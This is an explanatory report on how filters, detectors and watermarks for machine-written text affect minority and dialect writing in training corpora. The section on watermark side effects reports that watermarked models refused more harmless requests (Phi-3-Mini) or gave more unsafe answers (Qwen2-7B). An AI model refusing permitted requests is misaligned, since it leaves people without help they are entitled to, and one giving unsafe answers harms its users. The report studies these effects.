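A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. In one example, a Wikipedia passage about the First Amendment scored 1.6, and the abstract of a paper about a word database scored 44.5.

The researchers tested the filter on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The pool began with 15,000 human texts from Wikipedia, BBC news and scientific abstracts. In each of ten steps, the model continued 1,000 human openings, and the researchers added the results to the pool. They then rescored everything and fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 texts with the highest perplexity.

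Without a filter, Llama2-7B trained only on its own output repeatedly wrote "The church is a" by the fifth step. When it was trained on the combined data, its score on a common-sense sentence-completion test fell by about 23% in ten steps. With the filter, its output was about as varied as after training on random human texts, its common-sense score was slightly higher, and it was less likely to put nearly all its probability on a single next word.

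Nearly all the texts the filter selected were human-written. Chance explains part of this, since the pool was about 94% human at the first step, but by the last step it was only about 60% human. The filter therefore acted much like a detector, and it used the same kind of predictability statistic that some detectors use. Unlike a detector, it also rejected predictable human text. Wikipedia supplied fewer than 100 of the 1,000 selected texts at each step.

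Another experiment supports rejecting such text. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 human texts and 10,000 machine-written ones by perplexity and fine-tuned a separate model on each tenth. Models trained on more predictable texts concentrated more of their probability on a few words. This held for human text too, although machine text did more harm.

### Unusual views and noise

This filter looks promising for preserving minority communities' writing, because a community's text about its customs should be hard to predict for a model that has rarely encountered them. The score also changes as the model trains. After the model trained mostly on BBC news, news became easier to predict, and the next selection contained more scientific abstracts. Text expressing a view that the model was starting to lose could return to the training set in the same way.

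Perplexity is a poor measure of unusual ideas because it averages over every word, and most words in an essay with an unusual view are ordinary. Suppose a clearly written essay of 500 tokens has a perplexity of 12, and ten of its tokens express an unusual view of mourning. If the model assigns each of those ten a probability 100 times lower than that of the token a conventional essay would have there, the conventional essay's perplexity would be 10.9, only slightly lower. If a bad scanner then garbled 50 tokens of the conventional essay, making each 100 times less likely, its perplexity would rise to about 17, and the filter would rank it above the clean essay with the unusual view.

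So the filter mostly favours unusual language. Dialect, borrowed words and local names raise the score, which helps communities that use them. A minority that argues its case in standard English gets little advantage, and technical abstracts full of jargon may displace its writing.

Gambetta and colleagues point out that their pool contained no random text and that the selected machine-written texts were well formed. For other corpora, they propose an upper limit on perplexity to keep out noise. But text in a language the model was barely trained on can also have very high perplexity, so a single limit for the whole corpus could remove text in Quechua, for example, as well as scanning errors. Separate limits for each language would reduce this risk, if there is enough text to set them.

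*ForTIFAI* (2025) applies a similar idea to single tokens. Training skips tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, so no document has to be removed. Dropping many ordinary tokens from the calculation would give more weight to the ten unusual tokens in the mourning essay, and also to the garbled tokens in the scanned essay.

### Measuring repetition without a model

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, proposes a filter that looks only for variety within a document. At each word, a program finds the shortest sequence starting there that has not occurred earlier in the text. If Λᵢ is the length of that sequence at word i, and the text has n words, the estimated entropy rate is

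n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ).

In a text of twelve different words, every sequence has length 1 and the score is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits per word. A text with "The church is a" written three times also has twelve words, but the repeated sequences are long, so the score is less than half as high.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own output for six rounds. In each round the model wrote 80 long documents on 40 topics, and 40 of those documents became the next training set. Mitchell chose them at random in one series, by highest entropy rate in another, and by the model's average uncertainty about the next word in a third. This last measure is closely related to surplexity but not identical, since it is calculated over all the words the model might have written. The changes in the table are relative to random choice.

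| After six rounds | Random choice | Model uncertainty | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate, bits per word | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Different three-word phrases | | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | | −3% | −19% |

The last three gains from the uncertainty filter were not statistically significant. According to Mitchell, the original model's uncertainty depended mostly on how familiar a topic was. After one round of fine-tuning, all the documents had nearly the same score, so the filter was choosing almost at random. Mitchell found that surplexity scores bunched together in the same way, but did not train a series of models with a surplexity filter.

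This doesn't contradict the results of Gambetta and colleagues, because their pool always contained thousands of human texts, while Mitchell's contained none. Surprise seems to work well for picking out human text from a mixture but poorly for choosing among a model's own documents. The entropy-rate filter was better at choosing among a model's own documents, but it only slowed the decline. The documents it chose from the original model averaged 3.98 bits per word, far above the 1.43 bits of the final output. All the series lost the same amount of accuracy on a common-sense test.

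For minority views, variety across documents matters more than variety within each one, since forty essays that never repeat a phrase can all defend the same custom. The entropy-rate filter made documents slightly more alike, with an overlap score of 0.086, compared with 0.075 for random choice and 0.060 for the uncertainty filter. Mitchell suggests a related score that would favour documents unlike those from earlier rounds, which comes closer to protecting minority views.

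The filter could also remove writing that repeats itself on purpose. Laments, prayers and folk tales often have refrains, and a program that counts repeated phrases can't distinguish a refrain from the output of a model stuck in a loop. Short texts are a problem here as well, because the estimate is too high for them. When testing the measure, Mitchell therefore scored the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded shorter ones. A developer who discarded such short documents from a web corpus would lose most comments and many community pages.

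### From small experiments to a web corpus

All of these experiments were far smaller in scale than pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned models of at most 8 billion parameters for six to ten rounds, on English text, and some rounds used only 40 documents. Drayson and colleagues suggest that their method could help larger models even more, since other research has found worse collapse in those, but they did not test this.

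The amount of computation a filter needs affects whether it is practical. Computing perplexity takes very roughly a third as much computation as training on the same text, and Gambetta and colleagues rescore the whole pool every round. To save money, they suggest scoring only a sample or reusing old scores. A much smaller model could also do the scoring, but its perplexity scores would differ from those of the model being trained.

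Mitchell's score takes less than 10 milliseconds for a document of 1,500 words. At that speed, 1,000 processor cores could score 15 billion documents in about 42 hours. The program never needs retraining when a new model appears, but it misses any machine-written page that doesn't repeat itself.

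## When filters remove minority writing

Even an accurate filter deletes some human writing. The harm to a minority depends on how much more often the filter wrongly flags the minority's documents than other people's. In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, models wrote 25%, and members of a minority wrote 2% of the rest. A detector catches 95% of the machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of the majority's. The table shows what remains after a developer deletes every flagged document, if the detector wrongly flags 10% or 60% of the minority's documents.

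| | Before | Minority rate 10% | Minority rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority documents | 735,000 | 727,650 | 727,650 |
| Minority documents | 15,000 | 13,500 | 6,000 |
| Machine documents | 250,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Minority share of human text | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Minority share of all text | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the minority's share of human text falls slightly, but its share of the whole corpus rises because the filter removes so much machine text. A model trains on the whole corpus, so this filter probably helps the minority on balance, as long as the machine text didn't express the minority's views. The break-even point is about 25%. At 60%, both shares drop to 0.8%, and the minority would be better off with no filter.

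Even the milder filter deletes 1,500 minority documents, some of which may contain views that appear nowhere else. It also leaves almost as many machine documents as minority ones. In the worst case, if all those machine documents were about the minority, they would make up nearly half of the text about it.

### Learners of English

The 60% in the example is close to a rate that researchers have measured. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 got past every detector.

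The likely reason is that learners use a smaller range of words, which makes their text easier to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. A developer who filtered with these detectors would have thrown away most of the original TOEFL essays and kept most of ChatGPT's rewrites of them.

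These results are now mainly of historical interest. The samples were small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided that last problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers that native speakers had corrected for Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. They ran 13 detectors at their default settings. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, they counted every flag as a false positive. These are the rates for some of the detectors:

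| Detector | Original drafts | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Four of the 13 detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the drafts, and six flagged more than 88%. MAGE is a classifier trained on the same collection that Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos used for their resampling filter. The share of drafts it flagged fell by more than half after native speakers corrected them, so non-native phrasing seems to have caused many of its mistakes. The same corrections raised the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged. The paper's tables differ somewhat on the size of these changes, but not on their direction for these two detectors. Not every detector therefore puts non-native writers at a disadvantage, and a developer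 can test which ones to avoid.

The study includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so the extreme rates may only mean that the default thresholds don't suit academic prose. The near-zero rates also don't measure how much machine text those detectors would catch. A detector could wrongly flag few manuscripts because it flags almost nothing, which would leave most machine text in the corpus. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the machine-written texts in a test set covering several languages other than English.

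There is other evidence that the gap has narrowed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differed significantly only in texts of under 300 words, though this is the company's claim about its own product. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper about detection in Russian, cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. So the gap has not closed everywhere, but a developer who chooses a detector carefully can probably avoid a false positive rate close to 61% on long English texts.

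### Dialects and small languages

The evidence on dialects is more worrying. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors on human writing from 41 groups. All three work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. They report a measure called recall and treat a low value as a sign that the detector mistakes human text for machine text. They don't define it precisely, but if it means the percentage of human texts that the detector recognised as human, the results are:

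| Detector | Learners of English | Other students | African American English | Singlish | Standard American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 77 | 85 | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| E5-small | 20 | 24 | 71 | 35 | 97 |
| RADAR | 63 | 65 | 52 | 25 | 72 |
| ZipPy | 17 | 23 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

The gap between learners and other students is at most eight points, but three of the four detectors have much larger gaps between dialects. For E5-small, the implied false positive rates are 3% for Standard American, 29% for African American English and 65% for Singlish, the English of Singapore. Part of these gaps may come from differences in length and subject rather than dialect, because the samples came from separate collections of mostly short, informal text.

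Open detectors also make many mistakes on everyday writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 audit in which Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres. Open detectors mistook up to 78% of the human text for machine text. When they capped false positives at 0.5%, only one commercial detector still caught machine writing. For many groups, there are no measurements. For example, the evidence that detectors misjudge autistic people's writing is still anecdotal.

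In small languages, a detector may miss machine text instead of removing human writing. Jarvis and colleagues found that GPT-2 has more trouble predicting sentences in Indonesian and Albanian than in English. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-written will therefore tend to keep both human and machine text in those languages, which fits the low catch rate of Binoculars outside English. Classifiers can still mistake human writing for machine text, as Open Pangram did on old pages that mixed English with another language.

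### The word list behind C4

Developers were deleting minority writing well before ChatGPT. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One of their cleaning rules deleted every document that contained any of about 400 obscene or offensive words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

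*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this rule. The rule removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). Long documents are more likely to be removed because a single listed word is enough. If such a word appears on average once in every 10,000 words, the rule deletes about 3% of 300-word pages and 26% of 3,000-word pages. AI-text detectors are least accurate on short texts, so a developer who uses both filters could lose a community's short comments as well as its long essays.

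To find out whose writing the rule deleted, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of English dialects, trained on 60 million tweets. By its estimate, the rule removed:

| Variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus were in African American English. Judging from these figures, the share was about 0.11%, or roughly 440,000 documents, before the word list was applied, and about 255,000 of those survived. The rule made the shortage considerably worse, but most of it already existed. Other cleaning rules may have contributed, such as one that kept a document only if a program rated it at least 99% likely to be in English.

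The 42% could be too high. If the dialect model learned from tweets that some of the listed words are typical of African American English, it would assign documents containing those words to that dialect more often. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 42% and 6%.

The subjects of the deleted documents matter as much for values as their dialect does. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. In a small sample they read, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

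So most of those documents were the kind the rule targeted, but the rule also deleted legislative debates about same-sex marriage, from which a model could learn how people argue about a contested moral question. A word list also cannot distinguish an insult from the same word used by people who have reclaimed it. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web text at all. Their objection would also apply to a list of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", if people in some countries already used those words more than people elsewhere.

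### Selection against a partial reference

A filter can also compare each text with a sample of good text and keep the most similar, instead of looking for forbidden words. According to Dodge and colleagues, GPT-3's developers cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl to 570 gigabytes by applying this kind of filter and removing duplicates. If the sample is narrow, the filter keeps only a narrow range of writing. Qiao and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer repeatedly uses a narrow sample to select a model's own output.

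In their mathematical setup, the data follow a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions. In each round, a model learns the mean and variance of everything collected so far and generates new candidates. The developer keeps the fraction α of them closest to a fixed target, which stands for the centre of the local sample, and adds those to the collection. Nothing ever leaves the collection, so this is a form of accumulate. Without selection, the expected variance would settle near its original value, as the accumulation experiments showed. With selection, Qiao and colleagues prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero. The rate follows a power law,

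total variance after t rounds = O(t^−ψ),

which means that it falls at least as fast as some constant times t^−ψ. The exponent ψ is positive, and stricter selection makes it larger.

A one-dimensional case shows where the power law comes from. Let V be the variance of the collection, and suppose the target is at its centre. The selected samples are closer together than the candidates, so their variance is BV, with B below 1. By round t, the new batch makes up one part in t + 1 of the collection, which gives

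V(t) = V(t − 1) × (1 − (1 − B)/(t + 1)).

Multiplying these factors together gives a decline roughly proportional to t^−(1 − B), so ψ is 1 − B. For large samples, the remaining variance is:

| Share of candidates kept | ψ | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.38 | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 0.97 | 10% | 1.2% |

Discarding only the most unusual tenth of the candidates each round removes more than half of the variance in ten rounds. The original human data stay in the collection, but each new model trains mostly on output that the filter has already narrowed.

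The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that human writing follows a bell curve, which it doesn't, and that a developer's idea of good text has one centre, when it may have several. It also assumes that the process starts near the target and stays there, and that no new human text arrives. The theorem covers selection only among the model's outputs, so it doesn't describe a filter that deletes human documents.

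Qiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations with other distributions. After 200 rounds of accumulating data without selection, the spread was still between 95% and 104% of its original value. With selection, it was below 15% in every case, and larger samples did not prevent the loss. One distribution contained a small cluster, the closest of these cases to a minority. The cluster survived selection even though the overall spread fell by more than 85%, ending at 16% to 17% of the total, compared with 21% to 28% without selection. When each round also discarded the old data, selection eliminated the cluster in two of three runs and left about 1% in the third.

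The experiments with real data had mixed results. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators on three collections and selected images by their similarity to an unrepresentative local sample. All three standard selection methods covered less of the real variety than random selection did on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals. They did as well or better on the other two collections, and much better on photographs of faces. The researchers suggest that faces resemble one another enough for even a skewed sample to capture their main features. They also trained Llama-2-7B on news summaries, using only technology articles to select its output. The model did worse on other subjects than one whose training texts they had selected at random.

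### A reference that several holders share

The remedy that Qiao and colleagues propose is for several data holders to judge the candidates together without showing one another their data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, as if both were heaps of sand. One version of the method looks for an average reference, the distribution Q that minimises

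λ₁W(Q, Q₁)² + … + λₖW(Q, Qₖ)²,

where Q₁ to Qₖ are the holders' data, W is the distance, and the weights λ are usually equal. The holders approximate Q by exchanging intermediate distributions instead of their documents. They can then reuse it in later rounds, which keeps the cost down.

The other version keeps the holders separate. Each one scores every candidate, and the developer chooses the set with the highest total of

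log(1 + s₁) + … + log(1 + sₖ),

where s₁ is how well the chosen set as a whole serves the first holder, and so on. The logarithm gives priority to holders whom the set has served badly so far. If one holder's score is already 99 and another's is 0, one more point for the first adds 0.01 to the total, and one more point for the second adds 0.69. This is attractive for a minority, because further examples of what the majority already has soon count for almost nothing.

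It also did better in the tests. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.58 for covering the variety in the real data, compared with 0.48 for random selection and 0.35 to 0.47 for the methods with a local reference. The average reference scored 0.57 but produced worse images when the holders' data differed greatly.

All of these tests used images. The method helps a community only if the community, or someone acting for it, is one of the holders. If its texts are a tiny part of a large company's data, the method doesn't score them separately. Qiao and colleagues also warn that if most of the holders share a bias, the method could impose that bias on everyone.

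### Thresholds and weights for each group

For detectors, the obvious correction is to require a higher score before deleting text from a group with many false positives. Nobody seems to have tested this on a training corpus, but a rough calculation shows how much more machine text the detector would miss. Assume that the scores of human and machine text follow bell curves of equal width, and that the detector catches 95% of machine text, as in the million-document example. Raising the minority's threshold until its false positive rate falls from 10% to 1% also lowers the share of machine text caught under that threshold from 95% to 73%. If the false positive rate starts at 60%, the share caught falls to 17%, which makes the detector nearly useless for that group.

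The developer also has to know which threshold applies to a document. Dodge and colleagues consider inferring an author's identity from a web page infeasible and ethically questionable. Properties of the page itself are easier to use. Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate false positive rates separately by language, type of domain, length of text and how central the site is. A developer could set thresholds by the same properties. About 400 old pages from a community's own sites would be enough to estimate its false positive rate to within five percentage points, though old pages may not resemble what the community writes now.

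Instead of deleting flagged documents, a developer can give them less weight. In the example with a 60% rate, counting each flagged document as 0.3 of a document raises the minority's share of human text from 0.8% under deletion to 1.2%. But it also raises machine text's share of the total weight from less than 2% to 10%.

It would be better to set a flagged document's weight by the chance that a human wrote it, which varies greatly between groups. In the whole corpus, humans wrote only about 6% of the flagged documents. But suppose the minority's own sites hold its 15,000 documents and only 1,000 machine-written ones. The detector flags 9,000 of the minority's documents and 950 of the machine-written ones. Humans therefore wrote 90% of the flagged documents on those sites, and the developer should keep those flagged documents at nearly full weight.

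Giving extra weight to the surviving documents is less satisfactory. Counting each of the 6,000 survivors 2.5 times would restore the minority's share, but the survivors are the documents the detector scored as most human, which may be the ones written most like the majority's. If people describe a custom mainly in dialect, the extra weight won't bring back the descriptions that the filter deleted.

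### Review by the community

Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic curation may remove authentic but rare or reclaimed language while leaving machine text in place. They argue that the affected communities should lead efforts to prevent model collapse, because nobody can assume that other researchers share those communities' aims. Members could, for example, check what a filter is about to delete. At two minutes each, the 9,000 wrongly flagged documents in the example would take 300 hours to check. That is a lot of unpaid work for a small group, but a developer could afford to pay for it.

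How well this works depends on the reviewers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 study in which five people who used language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles. In a Japanese web survey from the same year, participants recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which telling people that a text came from an AI affected their judgment more than the text itself did. So reviewers need experience with chatbots, and they shouldn't see the detector's verdict before they decide.

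Community members can also check whether an account of a custom is accurate. Their checks would catch text such as the Scots Wikipedia articles, which detectors would miss.

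## Watermarks and labels: SynthID-Text and the laws that require marking

A watermark is a statistical signal that the company running a model adds to the model's word choices. Anyone who holds the secret key can later test a text for that signal, and unlike a detector, the test doesn't depend on the writer's style.

### A green list and a secret key

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes the simplest scheme. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then adds a bonus to the model's score for every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Between a green and a red token that were equally likely, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red token had a 99.9%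 probability, the combined probability of the green alternatives rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the watermark rarely makes the model pick a wrong word when only one is right.

Testing a text doesn't require the model. Someone with the key recreates the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. If each list holds half of the vocabulary, text written without the key should be about half green. For T tokens, of which g are green, the test statistic is

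z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

In 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. A count of 130 gives z = 4.24, which chance alone would produce about once in 90,000 texts. With a threshold of z > 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would be wrongly flagged as watermarked.

These odds come from the random lists, so they don't depend on the writer's variety of English. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that the finding about detectors and non-native English writers doesn't carry over directly to watermark tests.

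Repetition is an exception. Suppose a 200-token lament consists of a 20-token refrain sung ten times. The refrain has about a 13% chance of containing at least 13 green tokens, and ten repetitions turn 13 into 130. The test would then give odds of 1 in 90,000 for a result that occurs in about one such lament in eight. Counting each repeated sequence only once solves the problem, and a developer should check that a detector does this before using it on prayers or folk tales.

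### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus changes the model's probabilities, and therefore what it tends to write. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which is designed to avoid this. The key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. With three independent sets of scores, it draws eight candidates and runs a three-round knockout tournament. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates, so it makes more sense to calculate the outcome's probabilities directly.

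A word that the model would choose 10% of the time has a 19% chance of appearing at least once in two draws, and a 1% chance of appearing twice. It therefore wins a single round 19% of the time if only its score is 1, and 1% of the time if only the alternative's is. The same calculation for other words gives:

| Normal probability | Key favours the word | Key favours the alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
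| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

The average equals the original probability, so this watermark doesn't sharpen output the way a low temperature does.

But that holds only across many different contexts. In any one context, the key favours the same word every time. If a thousand people ask about mourning customs and the model begins each answer with the same few words, the rare continuation has a 19% chance in every answer or a 1% chance in every answer, and further rounds push that chance closer to 100% or 0%. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of diversity between responses in the version they tested. Operators can reduce the loss by varying the random seed.

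To check the effect on quality, DeepMind compared nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down did not differ significantly. Because each rating reflects one user's opinion of one answer, the ratings can't show whether answers became more similar across users, which is the loss that matters for minority views.

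Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. OpenAI also built a text watermark but chose not to release it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text everywhere and that users would not be able to turn it off. Anthropic has since added the watermark to many older models.

### What a watermark test would remove from a corpus

Nemecek and colleagues tested how often text marked by the open-source version of SynthID-Text can be detected, using two downloadable models and 500 prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the test detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code, it was barely better than chance. They used the simplest scoring method, and the trained detector included in the open-source release may do better.

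The table compares the watermark test with a detector that is right 86% of the time, using the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 240 of them written by models. The watermark rows assume that each document is 400 tokens long and that the test catches 57% of the documents that carry the mark.

| Filter | Human documents lost | Machine documents left | Machine share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 106 | 33 | 5% |
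| Watermark test, all model text marked | 8 | 103 | 12% |
| Watermark test, half marked | 8 | 170 | 18% |

Under the formula from the accumulation experiments, a view that starts at 10% would settle at 8.8% without a filter, at 9.5% with the watermark test if all model text is marked, and at 9.1% if half is. With the detector it would settle at 9.8%, but only if the detector's mistakes fell equally on all views. A developer who doubts that could reasonably prefer the watermark test, which provides a good part of the benefit and discards very little human writing from anyone.

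The watermark is weaker when the next word is more predictable, so detectors are likely to miss the most conventional machine text, such as an essay that repeats the standard view in the standard words. With one tournament round and two equally likely words, the average score of the chosen word rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, it rises only to 0.545, and a text made up of such choices must be nearly eight times as long to give the same z-score. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models, and models tuned with human feedback, tend to produce more predictable text, which weakens the signal further.

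Detection may also vary by language. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven quality and detectability. No company has published detection rates by language for a watermark it uses, so outsiders can't tell how much machine-written text a test would miss in a given language, such as Welsh.

Each provider also has its own key. If a developer tests every document against 20 keys, and each test wrongly flags 1% of human text, about 18% of human documents will fail at least one test. To keep the total at 1%, the developer has to lower each test's false positive rate to about 0.05%, and each test then catches less machine text, especially in short documents.

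A negative watermark test proves very little, because many models add no watermark. SynthID-Text works by changing the program that picks words, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can use a program without that change. Apart from Gemini's output, most of the model text that people put online between late 2022 and August 2026 also has no mark that a company has offered to test for. Developers can use archives for text from before that period and watermarks for part of the text that comes after, but for the nearly four years in between they have only detectors.

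### Edited and translated text

Editing weakens the signal partly by diluting it. If someone pastes 200 marked tokens, 130 of them green, into a page with 800 tokens of their own, about 530 of the page's 1,000 tokens are green, and z falls from 4.24 to 1.9. According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, a watermark usually survives light edits, loses much of its strength when another model rewrites the text, and does not survive translation. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) say in *Watermarking* that no watermark can withstand a determined effort to remove it. A content farm that wants its pages in training data can make that effort, but most ordinary users won't know their text is marked.

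A watermark test is better than a detector for the village woman whose grammar a chatbot corrected. The watermark exists only in words the model chose, and Anthropic says the corrections in a proofread text may be too few to register. But if she had written the account in her own language and asked Claude to translate it, Claude would have chosen every word, so the whole translation would carry the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes a similar point about press releases that people draft themselves and then have Claude clean up or translate.

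Suppose a minority's views make up 2% of the human-origin views in a corpus, and 40% of its documents are marked translations of its own writing, compared with 5% of the majority's. A filter that catches 57% of marked documents would cut the minority's share to 1.6%. The filter would correctly detect words that a model chose, but the developer would be wrong to treat the views they express as the model's.

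A watermark can expose text that only appears to come from a community. If publishers now use a watermarked model for the bulk translations that fill much of the web in small languages, a test can identify those translations, which a cutoff date cannot do. The test can't show which language a translation was made from, though. A developer could keep a marked page when the same site carries an unmarked original in the community's language, or train on the original instead.

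### Side effects on the models

Watermarking can also change how a model behaves. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It compared unwatermarked output with output from the green-list scheme and from Gumbel sampling, an older method that, like SynthID-Text, leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Both watermarks made answers less truthful. Their effect on safety depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, with reported increases of 14.2% under the green-list scheme and 43.5% under Gumbel sampling. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers.

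The Gumbel result is surprising, because a method that preserves the average shouldn't change the refusal rate that much. One possible reason is that chat systems put the same marker before every answer. If the random draws depend only on the last few tokens, they are identical for the first word of every answer, so a key that favours "Sorry" once will favour it every time. SynthID-Text could have a similar weakness. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that its open-source version starts each response with an empty context and ignores the prompt. An opening such as "Traditionally" or "Most people today" can decide which moral view the rest of an answer defends, so a key could favour one side across thousands of answers. Verma and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, and no one seems to have looked for this effect on moral questions.

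Their remedy is to generate two to four watermarked answers and keep the one rated highest by a separate program trained to predict which answers people prefer. This largely restored truthfulness and safety, but it could harm minority views more than the watermark does. If the program always rated the majority's view higher, a view found in 10% of answers would survive only when all four answers expressed it, or once in 10,000 times.

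A model fine-tuned on watermarked text learns to produce the watermark itself, according to two 2024 studies, by Gu and colleagues and by Sander and colleagues, cited in *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026). Sander and colleagues could detect this in an open model even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. A company with the watermark's key could therefore check a finished model for signs that its supposedly human training data included the company's output.

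Liu and Han's own experiment suggests a risk in repeated training. They had small models generate text in batches, gave every request in a batch the same random draws, and reused those draws in each round. One model's share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. It ended at 0.95 when the shared draws changed every round, and stayed above 0.99 when each request had its own draws. They compare the shared draws to a watermark without a key, which the models learn and repeated training amplifies. A real watermark's draws depend on the preceding words and so differ between texts, which should weaken the effect. The rapid loss also didn't occur at a temperature of 0.7. Still, it would be sensible to test a fixed key over several rounds before assuming that marked text is harmless to train on.

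### Article 50 and access to the detectors

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission lists text, audio, images and video as covered output. The marking technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. Systems launched before 2 August 2026 get a transition period.

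The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and those that don't substantially change the user's input or its meaning. A translation service could argue that it is exempt, though Anthropic marks translations anyway. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 50. But the duty falls on the provider of a system, and it seems hard to enforce against a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

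A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can comply, and around 190 organisations have signed it. According to the IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media, signatories promise to offer a way of detecting their marks, which can be a public specification, software or a free online service. But the law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts access to watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, because the method is less reliable.

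Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. People who assemble training data don't clearly fit any of these groups. A university building a Welsh corpus might qualify as a research or educational body, but a start-up building the same corpus probably wouldn't. The announced terms also don't guarantee that anyone can test billions of pages.

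Google can test a web crawl for Gemini's watermark and Anthropic can test for Claude's, so each can recognise and leave out its own model's text, but not the other's. A community organisation that wants to train a small model cannot detect either watermark. Keeping the detection key secret is a design choice, because other schemes let anyone verify a watermark with a public key without being able to forge it.

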